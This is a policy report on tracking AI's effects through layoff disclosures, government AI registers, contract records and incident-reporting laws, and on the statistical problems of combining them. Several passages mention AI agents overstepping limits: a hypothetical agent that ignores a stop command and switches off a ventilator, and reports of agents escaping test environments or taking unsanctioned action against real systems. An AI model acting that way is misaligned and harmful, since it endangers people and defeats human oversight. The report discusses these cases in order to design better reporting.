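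A company can cut jobs through a hiring freeze without having to file a layoff notice. Suppose it employs 1,000 customer-service staff, of whom 15% leave each year. If it buys a chatbot and stops replacing those who leave, it will have about 850 staff after one year and 722 after two. It will have eliminated 278 jobs without laying anyone off. New York's question would miss this loss even if every employer answered it honestly, and the loss may fall hardest on young people looking for a first job.

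Comparing the two kinds of filing could show how much of the problem is under-reporting. A researcher could find companies that attributed staff cuts to automation in their annual reports or calls with investors, and check whether their New York notices covered the same jobs but left the automation box empty. A few clear mismatches would be strong evidence that employers are avoiding the question. Finding none would be weaker evidence that they aren't, because many companies that file layoff notices are private and publish no annual report.

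### Proposals for wider job reporting

Several bills in New York would go further. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), introduced in January, would put the disclosure requirement into the WARN Act itself, which would settle whether employers have to answer. Another bill would require annual reports on AI's effects from listed companies and from businesses with more than 100 employees. These reports would cover hiring and unfilled positions as well as layoffs, so they could show a hiring freeze.

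A third bill would require notice of a "technological displacement", which includes the elimination of jobs wholly or "in substantial part" because of AI or other automation. Employers would have to name the AI system's supplier and describe the tasks it will take over. The bill would produce by far the most detailed record of the three, but the phrase "in substantial part" would leave employers plenty of room to argue that AI was a minor factor, and penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations would give them a strong reason to argue it.

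California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect in July 2027. It will require employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, but it does not change the size of layoff that requires a notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The state will publish a quarterly summary of these displacements. "Causes" sounds like a stricter test than New York's "contributed", so California could record fewer AI layoffs because of this wording rather than its labour market. Connecticut began requiring employers to address AI in layoff notices in October 2026.

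No federal rule yet requires employers to report layoffs linked to AI. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. The bill would require companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor about such layoffs, and the department would publish a report on them. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the House sponsors, said the data would also cover changes in hiring and retraining. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed either version. If neither becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

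## Government registers and procurement records

Registers list the AI systems that public bodies use, and procurement records list what those bodies buy. Both can show where AI is in use, though not where it fails, so they could help supply the usage data that incident reports lack and that is needed to calculate incident rates.

The simplest denominator a register can supply is the number of agencies that use a type of system. This count is crude because one agency may check a hundred benefit claims a year for fraud and another a million.

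The table compares what an entry contains in four registers.

| Information | US federal inventory | UK transparency records | EU database (planned) | California inventory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stage or status | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier | If the agency bought it | If there is one | Yes | No separate field |
| Data the system uses | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the public part | Categories only |
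| Safeguards | Only for deployed high-impact uses | Yes | Summaries from public bodies | Yes |
| How often staff use it | No | Yes | No | No |

Only the UK's form has a field for scale, such as the number of decisions a tool supports each month. Researchers can use the other three to count systems, but not to calculate a rate of errors per decision.

### The US federal inventory

A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the current rules. Agencies list each use in development, testing or operation, and any they ended in the past year. Each entry has up to 23 fields, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs and the vendor.

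Entries for deployed *high-impact* uses have nine more fields, including ones for testing, monitoring and appeals. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects such things as people's rights, safety or access to important services.

The US federal AI inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). The increase from 2024 to 2025 was 69%. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105% because it uses a lower 2024 figure of 1,757, apparently from an earlier tally.

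Neither percentage measures growth in use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokesperson told FedScoop that the increase came mostly from reporting research uses the agency had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA alone accounts for 28% of the government's increase. Many entries are also not in operation. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of entries with a known stage are pilots or still in development. About 9% of all entries are retired.

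The total also leaves out the most widespread kind of AI. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software as a group, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. A chatbot that 10,000 employees use for drafting therefore adds nothing to the total, even though a pilot used by three researchers can add one. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes estimated licence counts for these pooled uses. If every agency published such counts, they would be a much better denominator than the total.

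Counts of risky AI uses depend on how agencies classify them. In 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget merged two older categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", into a single "high-impact" category. Of the 272 uses that agencies had put in the older categories in 2024, 44 were not classified as high-impact a year later, so agencies did not have to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Das and colleagues found that most of these 44 entries gave no reason for the change, or only a template sentence.

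The uses that lost the high-impact label include machine-learning tools that help FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the cases Brookings examined, the agency argued that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. An agency can make that argument about almost any tool whose output a human reviews. Even among deployed uses that are labeled high-impact, more than 85% lack some of the required information on safeguards.

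Following a single system over time is difficult because 704 of the 2025 entries had no identifier. Das and colleagues linked 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025 by comparing titles and descriptions. On four questions that agencies had to answer for the same uses in both years, one agency supplied 89% of the answers that newly appeared, and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. The way one agency fills in the form can therefore create the appearance of a government-wide change in openness.

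Some agencies published no inventory for years. The Small Business Administration released its first in March 2026, and its officials could not determine why earlier ones were missing, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit agency.

### The UK's transparency records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) covers fewer systems in more depth. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments and other central bodies that serve the public to publish a record for any tool, in pilot or full use, that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences a decision affecting the public. Software that turns handwriting into text needs a record if it reads applications for a public service, but not if it digitises an archive.

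Estimates of the number of records vary. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, 2025) gives 59 for May 2025. Six months later, a minister told Parliament that there were "over 36" (*Public Sector*, Parallel Parliament, 2025), which was true but out of date. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives 125 for spring 2026. Tesseract's undated independent collection, *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

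Most of the rise since 2025 probably reflects a publication deadline. The government had promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record of every relevant tool its departments had identified by March of that year, and the OECD article confirms that it did. Some of these tools may have been in use for years. A researcher tracking adoption would need the date each tool went into service, not the date its record was published.

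### The EU database

Article 71 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to run a database of high-risk AI systems, and Article 49 determines who has to register. A provider must register a system for a listed use, such as hiring or credit, before putting it on the market. Public authorities that use such a system must register too, so the database should link products to at least some of their users. Private employers and banks do not have to register as users. The public part of the database will cover each system's purpose, status and countries of sale, with a short description of its data and operating logic.

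The database has two other large gaps. It excludes medical devices, toys and other regulated products, and systems for critical infrastructure are listed in national registers instead. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are listed in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Entries in that section omit the description of data and logic, and police forces do not have to add the summary of effects on fundamental rights that other public bodies provide.

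The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that make a system high-risk. Orrick gives December 2, 2027 as the date they take effect for listed uses, so registration will in practice begin then. The database will also omit older systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules, which makes it a poor count of systems in use for its first few years.

Providers must also register systems that fall within a listed area but that they have concluded are not high-risk. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty in the Omnibus, though the adopted law appears to have kept it in a simplified form. These entries could be among the most useful in the database because they would show outsiders which companies had exempted themselves. The American inventory has 110 entries in a similar category, for uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

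### California's missing systems

A 2023 California law requires an annual inventory of automated systems that assist or replace human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In the first survey, 198 of 204 state agencies replied and none reported such a system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

That answer was wrong. CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers state politics, pointed out that California used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend and had used one to stop unemployment benefits. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the prison department has been scoring prisoners with a program called COMPAS for at least a decade. The employment department's fraud software paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020. The first report's appendix lists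 both departments among the agencies that replied, so missing responses did not cause the error.

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use. Three assess prisoners and parolees, two look for student cheating, and one detects unemployment fraud. Anyone who took the first inventory's count of zero at face value would see the increase to six as rapid adoption.

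The Department of Technology attributed the change to closer questioning of agencies, but its report describes interviews only with agencies that had declared a high-risk system. Such interviews can correct mistaken entries, and six agencies withdrew systems afterwards, but the interviews cannot reveal systems that agencies never declared. The second count could therefore still be too low.

Register entries can show how a system affects people. Prisoners with the highest score on one listed risk tool cannot join certain community re-entry programmes, and they face stricter supervision on parole. The prison department cannot change an automated score, so anyone who disputes one has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. Incident reports would not include this information, because the system is working as intended.

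The law does not cover the courts or the University of California, as LAist notes, although courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing an AI tool that drafts orders. The inventory also omits Poppy, an assistant for state employees that uses Claude and other language models. Poppy may well fall outside the definition of high-risk, but an inventory that omits it cannot measure how much AI the state uses.

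### An audit of the Dutch register

In a survey for the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these systems, or about 22, were in the national Algorithm Register.

The 5% registration rate makes the failure look worse than it was, because organisations did not have to register every system (DataGuidance's *Netherlands*). Of the 433 systems, 167 were experimental and 141 had ended, which leaves 125. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 125, the register would have contained only about 18% of them. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. The auditors' list came from the same organisations, so it could be incomplete too.

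Das and colleagues describe how Lurie and colleagues matched the US federal inventory against two other kinds of public notice, one about systems that hold personal records and one about plans to collect information from the public. It was hard to follow one system across all three sources because they had no shared identifiers and agencies described systems at different levels of detail.

### Searching contract records

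Unlike registers, contract records exist whether or not anyone is monitoring AI, because agencies create them to buy things. Their disadvantage is that nobody designed them for finding AI.

1. **Choose keywords.** Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, looked for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the descriptions of new US federal contracts and found 1,743 from September 2023 to March 2026. Adding "machine learning" or "facial recognition" would find more. Short terms also bring in errors, since American health agencies write "AI/AN" for American Indian and Alaska Native. A European search needs terms in every official language, such as "KI" in German and "IA" in French.
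2. **Add product codes.** Codes for software and computer services can remove many false matches. They cannot identify AI by themselves, because they also cover ordinary software. Denford and colleagues used industry codes only to sort their results, and many of their contracts had no code yet.
3. **Remove duplicates.** An American contract can gain a new record whenever the agency changes it or adds money. In the EU's database, Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), each row is a *lot*, the smallest part of a tender that a buyer can award. *FOPPA* (2023), a study of French procurement, counted about 2.1 million award notices in TED but 7.2 million lots, so counting rows would more than triple the total.
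4. **Separate the ceiling from the money.** A contract's *ceiling* is the most the agency could spend under it. An *obligation* is money the agency has legally committed, though not necessarily paid yet. The American contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion but obligations of only $7.2 billion, about 8% of that.

The invented records below show how much these steps can change a result.

| Record | Ceiling | Newly committed | What to do |
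| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI tool to sort benefit claims | $10 million | $1 million | Keep |
| Change to the same contract | $10 million | $2 million | Merge with the first record |
| Health services for AI/AN communities | $4 million | $4 million | Remove |
| Machine learning to detect fraud | $3 million | $3 million | Add, using a broader keyword |
| Office software licences from a reseller | $50 million | $12 million | The search misses it |

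Searching for "AI" returns three contracts with ceilings totalling $24 million. Cleaning the data leaves two contracts with $6 million committed. Neither result includes the office software, even if it comes with an AI assistant that every employee uses. If the supplier adds the assistant in an update, the agency may not sign a new contract, and the record will still describe software licences.

Contractors and resellers create a similar gap, because the record names the company that holds the contract, not the developer of the model. According to news reports cited by Brookings, the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude through a contract with the data-analysis company Palantir in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A search for contracts held by Anthropic would have missed this use. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, lists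 Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and other large contractors as the main holders of contract value, so supplier names often reveal little about whose models the government depends on.

The growth figures also need caution. Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose by 966% between their 2024 and 2026 analyses, but the newer batch of contracts covers about 30 months and the older one about 20. They also credit the Defense Department with 657 contracts in 2024, although that year's whole batch contained 489, so some of the older figures seem to be running totals. Spending almost certainly rose steeply, but probably not by exactly 966%.

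Linking contracts to the federal inventory would help fill the gaps in both. OMB's form has a field for the vendor but none for a contract number. Agencies filled in the vendor field for only 115 of the 445 high-impact uses, according to AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, and some of those entries are placeholders such as "Not available".

### Defence, intelligence and police

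The Defense Department accounts for 1,319 of the 1,743 American contracts and 98.9% of their potential value, but it has no entries in the federal inventory. OMB exempts the department and the intelligence agencies, and other agencies may leave out AI that is part of a national security system.

American police agencies must report, and 170 of the Justice Department's entries support law enforcement. But the descriptions can be nearly useless. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that one FBI tool's output was described only as "text".

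European rules leave similar gaps. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Britain's Ministry of Defence must publish transparency records, but it can omit anything it could withhold under freedom-of-information law, including, in rare cases, a tool's existence. The British mandate does not cover local police forces, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a 2024 information request listed only two records from policing. NL Times (2024) reported that the Dutch audit also left out military and intelligence systems.

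These exemptions matter more than others because the exempt organisations can watch, detain or kill people. Other sources of evidence are also weak here. A rejected job applicant knows about the rejection and can complain, but someone under surveillance may never find out. Governments have also needed many people to carry out surveillance or repression, some of whom could refuse or speak out. If AI began to replace them, the change would appear first in the organisations that registers leave out, so a civilian inventory could show no sign of it.

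Some of this secrecy is justified, since details of a detection system can help people evade it. But a government can publish totals without revealing those details. OMB already requires one such total. Agencies must publish the number of high-impact uses that they keep out of the public inventory and for which they have waived a safeguard. The rule covers the Defense Department but not the intelligence agencies. A yearly count of exempt systems by broad purpose, such as logistics, surveillance or targeting, would extend this practice.

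Outsiders can also look for signs of government AI use without the government's cooperation. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. The detector flagged almost nothing from 2021. For 2026, it flagged an average of 10% of the text in *Military Review*, a US Army journal, and 13% in documents from China's internet regulator.

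The method can reach organisations that no inventory covers, and anyone can repeat it. But detectors are sometimes wrong, and an officer's use of a chatbot to draft an essay is very little evidence about the use of AI in surveillance or targeting. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest using changes in the scores to decide where to look more closely.

### California's procurement order

California's *Executive Order N-5-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on March 30, 2026, could produce another kind of record. It gave two state departments 120 days, until July 28, to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell to the state. In these certifications, a company would "attest to and explain" its safeguards against misuse of its technology, including the distribution of illegal content, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights such as unlawful surveillance.

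The order requires recommendations for these certifications, which "may" become part of state contracting, but does not create them. It does not require the recommendations or the companies' answers to be published, and it requires no list of the systems the state buys and no incident reports.

If California adopts the certifications, the state will have new records of what its suppliers have promised. Outsiders could use these records much as they use the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, if the state publishes them or releases them on request. The records would be less useful for tracking where AI is in use, because a company might submit one attestation for ten products that thirty agencies buy, and a reseller might describe its own policies without naming the model's developer.

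The state could fix this by requiring each attestation to include the contract number, the product, the agency and the underlying model. Those fields would let a researcher find AI inside general software contracts and check whether an agency had left a system out of the high-risk inventory. They would become more useful as agencies adopt more AI, because the same order directs agencies to give employees access to generative AI for general tasks, most of which the inventory does not cover.

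## Why the filings cannot simply be added together

A single index of AI's effects would have to combine records that differ in who files them, what triggers them and who can read them. The table compares eight of the disclosure and reporting duties.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Compulsory contents | How soon | To whom | Who may see it | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
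| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Four fields | 15 days | Cal OES | Officials; yearly summary from 2027 | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Draft template | 2 to 15 days | National authority or AI Office | Officials | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Nine items under the Code of Practice | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Officials | None |
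| US crash order | Listed carmakers and operators | Crash with the system recently engaged | Detailed form | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | NHTSA | Everyone, with some redactions | None in the file |
| US device reports | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals | Death, serious injury, some malfunctions | Detailed form, often incomplete | Usually 10 working days or 30 days | FDA or manufacturer | Everyone, for most reports | None |
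| US securities filings | Companies that sell shares to the public | Material information or a set date | Accounts and risks | 4 business days to 90 days | SEC | Everyone | Revenue, a rough proxy |
| New York layoff notices | Private employers with 50 or more full-time staff | Mass layoff or closure | Include an automation checkbox | 90 days in advance | Workers and state officials | Everyone, in part | None |
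| US federal AI inventory | Federal agencies | Any use of AI | Up to 23 fields, more for high-impact uses | Every year | OMB | Everyone, with exemptions | Number of systems |

New York and Illinois use the same reporting trigger and four fields as California but allow only 72 hours to report. None of the five incident-reporting duties provides the denominator needed to turn incident counts into rates. Researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rate only because the company publishes its mileage.

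### What one report counts

The filings record different kinds of things, so a total would have no common unit. A crash report describes a collision, a device report usually describes a patient or a malfunction, an SB 53 report describes a model's behaviour, and a procurement record describes a purchase.

Even records of the same kind can represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, nearly all of them from two entries that described platform-wide problems. A search of the OECD's monitor, limited to American incidents, returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general trend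 stories. The total for 2025 therefore depends on which database is searched and on whether matches, distinct cases or instances are counted.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many is still an open problem. If a faulty hiring tool wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants at 40 employers, one could reasonably count 1, 40 or 5,000 incidents. The simplest solution is to record all three counts.

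The thresholds for harm differ even more. A robotaxi operator may have to report a crash that causes just over $1,000 of damage, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than $1 billion. The EU AI Act leaves injuries from medical devices to other authorities. Counting only deaths would also be difficult. Most of the incident duties cover deaths to some extent, but SB 53 covers only certain deaths, and neither its form nor the crash file has to include the number of people who died.

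### One death, five reports

Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent built on a frontier model runs part of a regulated medical device. The agent ignores a stop command and switches off a ventilator, and the patient dies. The model's developer reports a loss of control to California, New York and Illinois. The hospital and the device's manufacturer each report the death to the FDA, so one death produces at least five reports.

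Researchers could merge duplicate crash reports because the reports were all in one public file. Here, the public could see only the FDA reports. Even officials with access to all five would struggle to match them, because the states do not require filers to name the model and the FDA's form has no field for the model inside a device. The European Commission's template has fields for a serial or batch number and a software version, but these identify the product rather than the model inside it.

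That gap could hide a widespread fault. Schwab and colleagues point out that every system built on a model inherits the model's capabilities, and that these may not be visible from any single application. If ten companies build products on the same model and each reports one strange failure, the failures will look unrelated. Two shared identifiers would help, one for the event and one for the model and its version. The model identifier would be harder to supply because a developer may update a model without changing its name, and the company selling the product may not know which version was running.

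### Four reasons a count can rise

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. That is a rise of 55%, but there are several things it could mean. For a compulsory duty, the number of reports is roughly:

reports = uses × harmful events per use × share the law covers × share that companies notice and file

Suppose people use a system a million times a year, with 100 harmful events. The law covers half of those events, and companies notice and file 40% of the covered ones, which gives 20 reports. Doubling the number of uses, the rate of harmful events per use, the share the law covers, or the share companies notice and file would give 40.

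| What doubles (invented) | From | To | Data that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | 1 million | 2 million | Miles, conversations or decisions per month |
| Harm per use | 100 per million | 200 per million | Outcomes for a random sample of uses, checked the same way each year |
| Coverage of the law | 50% | 100% | A second count under the old definition |
| Noticing and filing | 40% | 80% | Dates of discovery, outside audits, or a second list of events |

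The severity of reported incidents can also help explain a rise in reports. People overlook minor faults much more often than deaths, so if reports of minor faults double while reported deaths stay level, better detection is a more likely explanation than greater danger.

When a rule changes, as the crash order did in 2025, the agency can count one year's reports under both the old and new definitions. If the old definition yields 50 reports and the new one yields 80, analysts can multiply earlier counts by 1.6. This works only if the mix of events stays about the same, and the adjustment is less reliable for earlier years.

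### Separating use from danger

Two groups of researchers tried in 2026 to learn more from imperfect counts. In the method proposed by Mengesha and colleagues, the analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods and grades the evidence, ranking direct measurement highest, then a combination of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. The trends in harm and exposure then determine a category.

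| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The estimate for chatbots and self-harm was "mitigating", although total harm had grown. The simulation assigned 9.8% to "escalating" and 31.6% to no classification. The labels need the underlying numbers beside them, because "mitigating" could easily reassure a reader who doesn't know that more people came to harm.

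The method works poorly for deliberate misuse. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attacks go unreported. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a weak measure of exposure, the number of people who might be targeted rather than the number criminals actually targeted.

Abraham and colleagues borrowed from epidemic monitoring instead. They define six phases for a type of incident, running from no recorded cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control. To test this, they applied the same rules to the AI Incident Database's self-driving incidents and to California's mandatory collision reports. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. They also looked for abrupt changes and found five in California's series and three in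 the database's, but only two coincided.

They conclude that experts who know the technology should determine the phase, using the statistics as one input. That seems sensible, but their evidence is thin. They show how a reader could work out from the incident entries when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California, but they had already seen the state's data, and no independent panel tried the same exercise.

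Their other case, deepfakes, has no equivalent of mileage, so they used GitHub stars, which are bookmarks programmers give to software projects, for eight deepfake tools. After adjusting for these and for public interest, they found that risk jumped in March 2022, while the raw count of incidents surged only in 2023. The finding held when they changed the model's settings. But stars measure programmers' interest, not how many fake videos people make. If criminals moved to commercial apps, the star counts would not include the extra use, and the model's estimate of risk could rise simply because people were making more deepfakes.

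### Estimating the events that both lists miss

None of this shows how many events went unreported. *Capture-recapture* can sometimes estimate that number. Ecologists developed the method to count wild animals, and epidemiologists use it to correct disease counts. It needs two lists of the same kind of event.

Suppose a regulator has a list of 40 events and a patients' group has a list of 30, with 12 events on both. The regulator's list contains 12 of the group's 30 events, or 40%. If the group's list is a fair sample of all events, the regulator has found about 40% of the total:

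40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different events (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are on neither. With an overlap this small, chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 19 in either direction.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same kind of event, in the same place and period.
- The analyst can tell when two entries describe the same event. If missing identifiers hid three of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise to 133.
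- Appearing on one list does not change an event's chance of appearing on the other.
- Within at least one list, every event has the same chance of inclusion.

Notorious events violate the last two assumptions. Suppose there are still 100 events, but 16 were so widely reported that both lists include them. Of the other 84, the regulator finds 24 and the patients' group finds 14, with 4 on both lists by chance. The lists still have 40 and 30 entries, but they now share 20, so the estimate is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Since the lists contain 50 different events, the analyst would conclude that only 10 were missing when the true number was 50.

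Estimating the groups separately solves the problem in this example. The notorious events give 16 × 16 / 16 = 16, the others give 24 × 14 / 4 = 84, and the total is 100 again. In practice, nobody knows exactly which events count as notorious, though severity or press coverage would be a reasonable guide. The estimate will instead be too high if one list mostly contains events at hospitals and the other mostly events at home, because the lists will overlap too little.

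Cal OES could try this with its own files, because both developers and the public may report there, but it would need far more than a handful of reports. The method also cannot count events that could not have reached either list, such as the rejection of an applicant who never learns that software made the decision.

### Would a common form solve the problem?

A common reporting form is the most obvious remedy, and two organisations published detailed designs in 2025. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the OECD, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 possible fields from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps. They argue that countries should agree on a format now because aligning their systems later would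 be costly.

Only seven of the 29 fields are compulsory: title, description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the developer and the system's name and version are all optional. A complete report could therefore lack the facts needed to place it in a monthly count or match it to another report. Perset and colleagues let authorities make more fields compulsory, and any authority that wants usable statistics should start with those four. The optional field for breadth of deployment, which ranges from a pilot to use across several countries, would provide a very rough denominator.

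The other design comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes components for compulsory reports, including the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data (including documents such as system cards), those affected and the circumstances. CSET also recommends an independent agency that could uncover facts nobody knew when the report was filed. An earlier CSET paper called for combining compulsory reports with voluntary and citizen reports, which could together supply the second list needed for capture-recapture.

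Companies can interpret the same field differently. The Commission's template has fields for when an incident started and ended, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the end could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A company that fixes a credit model in May and compensates the last rejected borrower in November could give either date. An average incident length calculated from these answers would mix the two definitions.

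The EU has already tried a common form on a very large scale. Under its Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must send a record of the decision to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) lists the required contents, which include the restriction, its legal or contractual basis, and whether software detected the content or made the decision.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analyses all 353.12 million records that eight social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. X labelled 99.8% of the content it restricted as "synthetic media", a category meant for material such as AI-generated images. Pinterest and LinkedIn put everything under "other". TikTok, a video app, chose "text" more often than "video". X also reported no automation, although it always acted on the day the content appeared.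 Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated removal in their own reports, but marked none of their database records as fully automated.

Someone using the database to track AI-generated content would have concluded that almost everything X had to remove was AI-generated. This error was partly due to the form, which lacked suitable categories for some of the content the platforms moderated.

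From July 1, 2025, the Commission required platforms to use standard templates for their separate transparency reports, and it adjusted the database to match. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the results using 630.27 million records from the second half of that year. They compared the database with each platform's own report on how many actions the platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. The two counts should be the same.

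| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

YouTube's own figure was about 176 times the one in the database. Platforms also had to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, but several broke it down by country instead.

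The changes still helped. Facebook's and Pinterest's figures are fairly close, and the standard format let the researchers find the mismatches by checking the reports by computer. AI incident reports should also be easier to manage than moderation records, because there will be far fewer of them and an official can call a company about an unclear answer. A common form is worth having, but it needs worked examples for each category, automatic checks for implausible entries and a second record to compare it with.

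### Whether to require reports of near misses

Dixon and Frase would include near misses in compulsory reporting, but SB 53 and the EU AI Act leave near misses out almost entirely. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compare reporting in nine safety-critical industries and treat near-miss reporting as one of the main design choices for an American system.

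One argument for including near misses is that they give warning before anyone is hurt. Abraham and colleagues suggest that every serious incident may have less severe predecessors. Near misses also make trends easier to see, since a rise from 300 a year to 450 would almost certainly not be chance.

The main objection to a broad reporting duty is that weak reports could bury the important ones. Suppose an office can examine 500 reports a year. It would receive 20 reports under a narrow duty, 10 of them useful, and 4,000 under a broad duty, 80 of them useful. If the office picks 500 of the 4,000 at random, it will find about 10 useful ones, no more than under the narrow duty, and every company will have spent more time on paperwork. If fixed fields help the office choose 500 that include half of the useful ones, it will find 40. Whether a broad duty is worthwhile therefore depends heavily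 on how well officials can sort the reports.

Near misses are also harder to define than injuries, and if they were counted, the companies that monitor their systems most closely would look worst. Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit with regulators, when they voluntarily report near misses.

Requiring reports only for a short list of recognisable events would avoid much of the flood of reports. A law could require developers to report every time a model leaves its test environment or gains access to an outside system without permission, and let them report vaguer events voluntarily. Such events are common enough to count. Schwab and colleagues report that, in ten evaluation runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The law could also require developers to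 state how many test runs they had carried out, so that their counts would have a denominator, as this one does.

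## What confidentiality rules keep from the public

A law requiring developers to count their models' escapes would help outside researchers only if the researchers could see the counts. The authority that receives a report can usually read all of it. Other authorities, such as a legislature or a foreign regulator, may get a copy if the law allows it and the first authority agrees. The public may get a redacted copy, a yearly summary or nothing.

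| Record | Receiving authority | Other authorities | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 incident report | Cal OES | Legislature, Governor, federal government and state agencies, if California officials choose to share it | Anonymised yearly summary |
| SB 53 summary of risks from internal use | Cal OES staff with a need to know | No stated power to share it | Nothing |
| EU serious-incident report | National authority or AI Office | Other EU authorities, and foreign regulators under an agreement | Nothing required |
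| US vehicle crash report | NHTSA | At least the public file | Most fields |

### California's records exemption and annual report

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request state documents, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, developers' summaries of risks from internal use, and employees' whistleblower reports, according to the text on the legal-research site Counsel Stack. The exemption removes the public's right to demand these records but does not by itself forbid officials from releasing them. Access to the internal-use summaries must also be limited to staff with a specific need to know, which comes close to a ban on releasing them.

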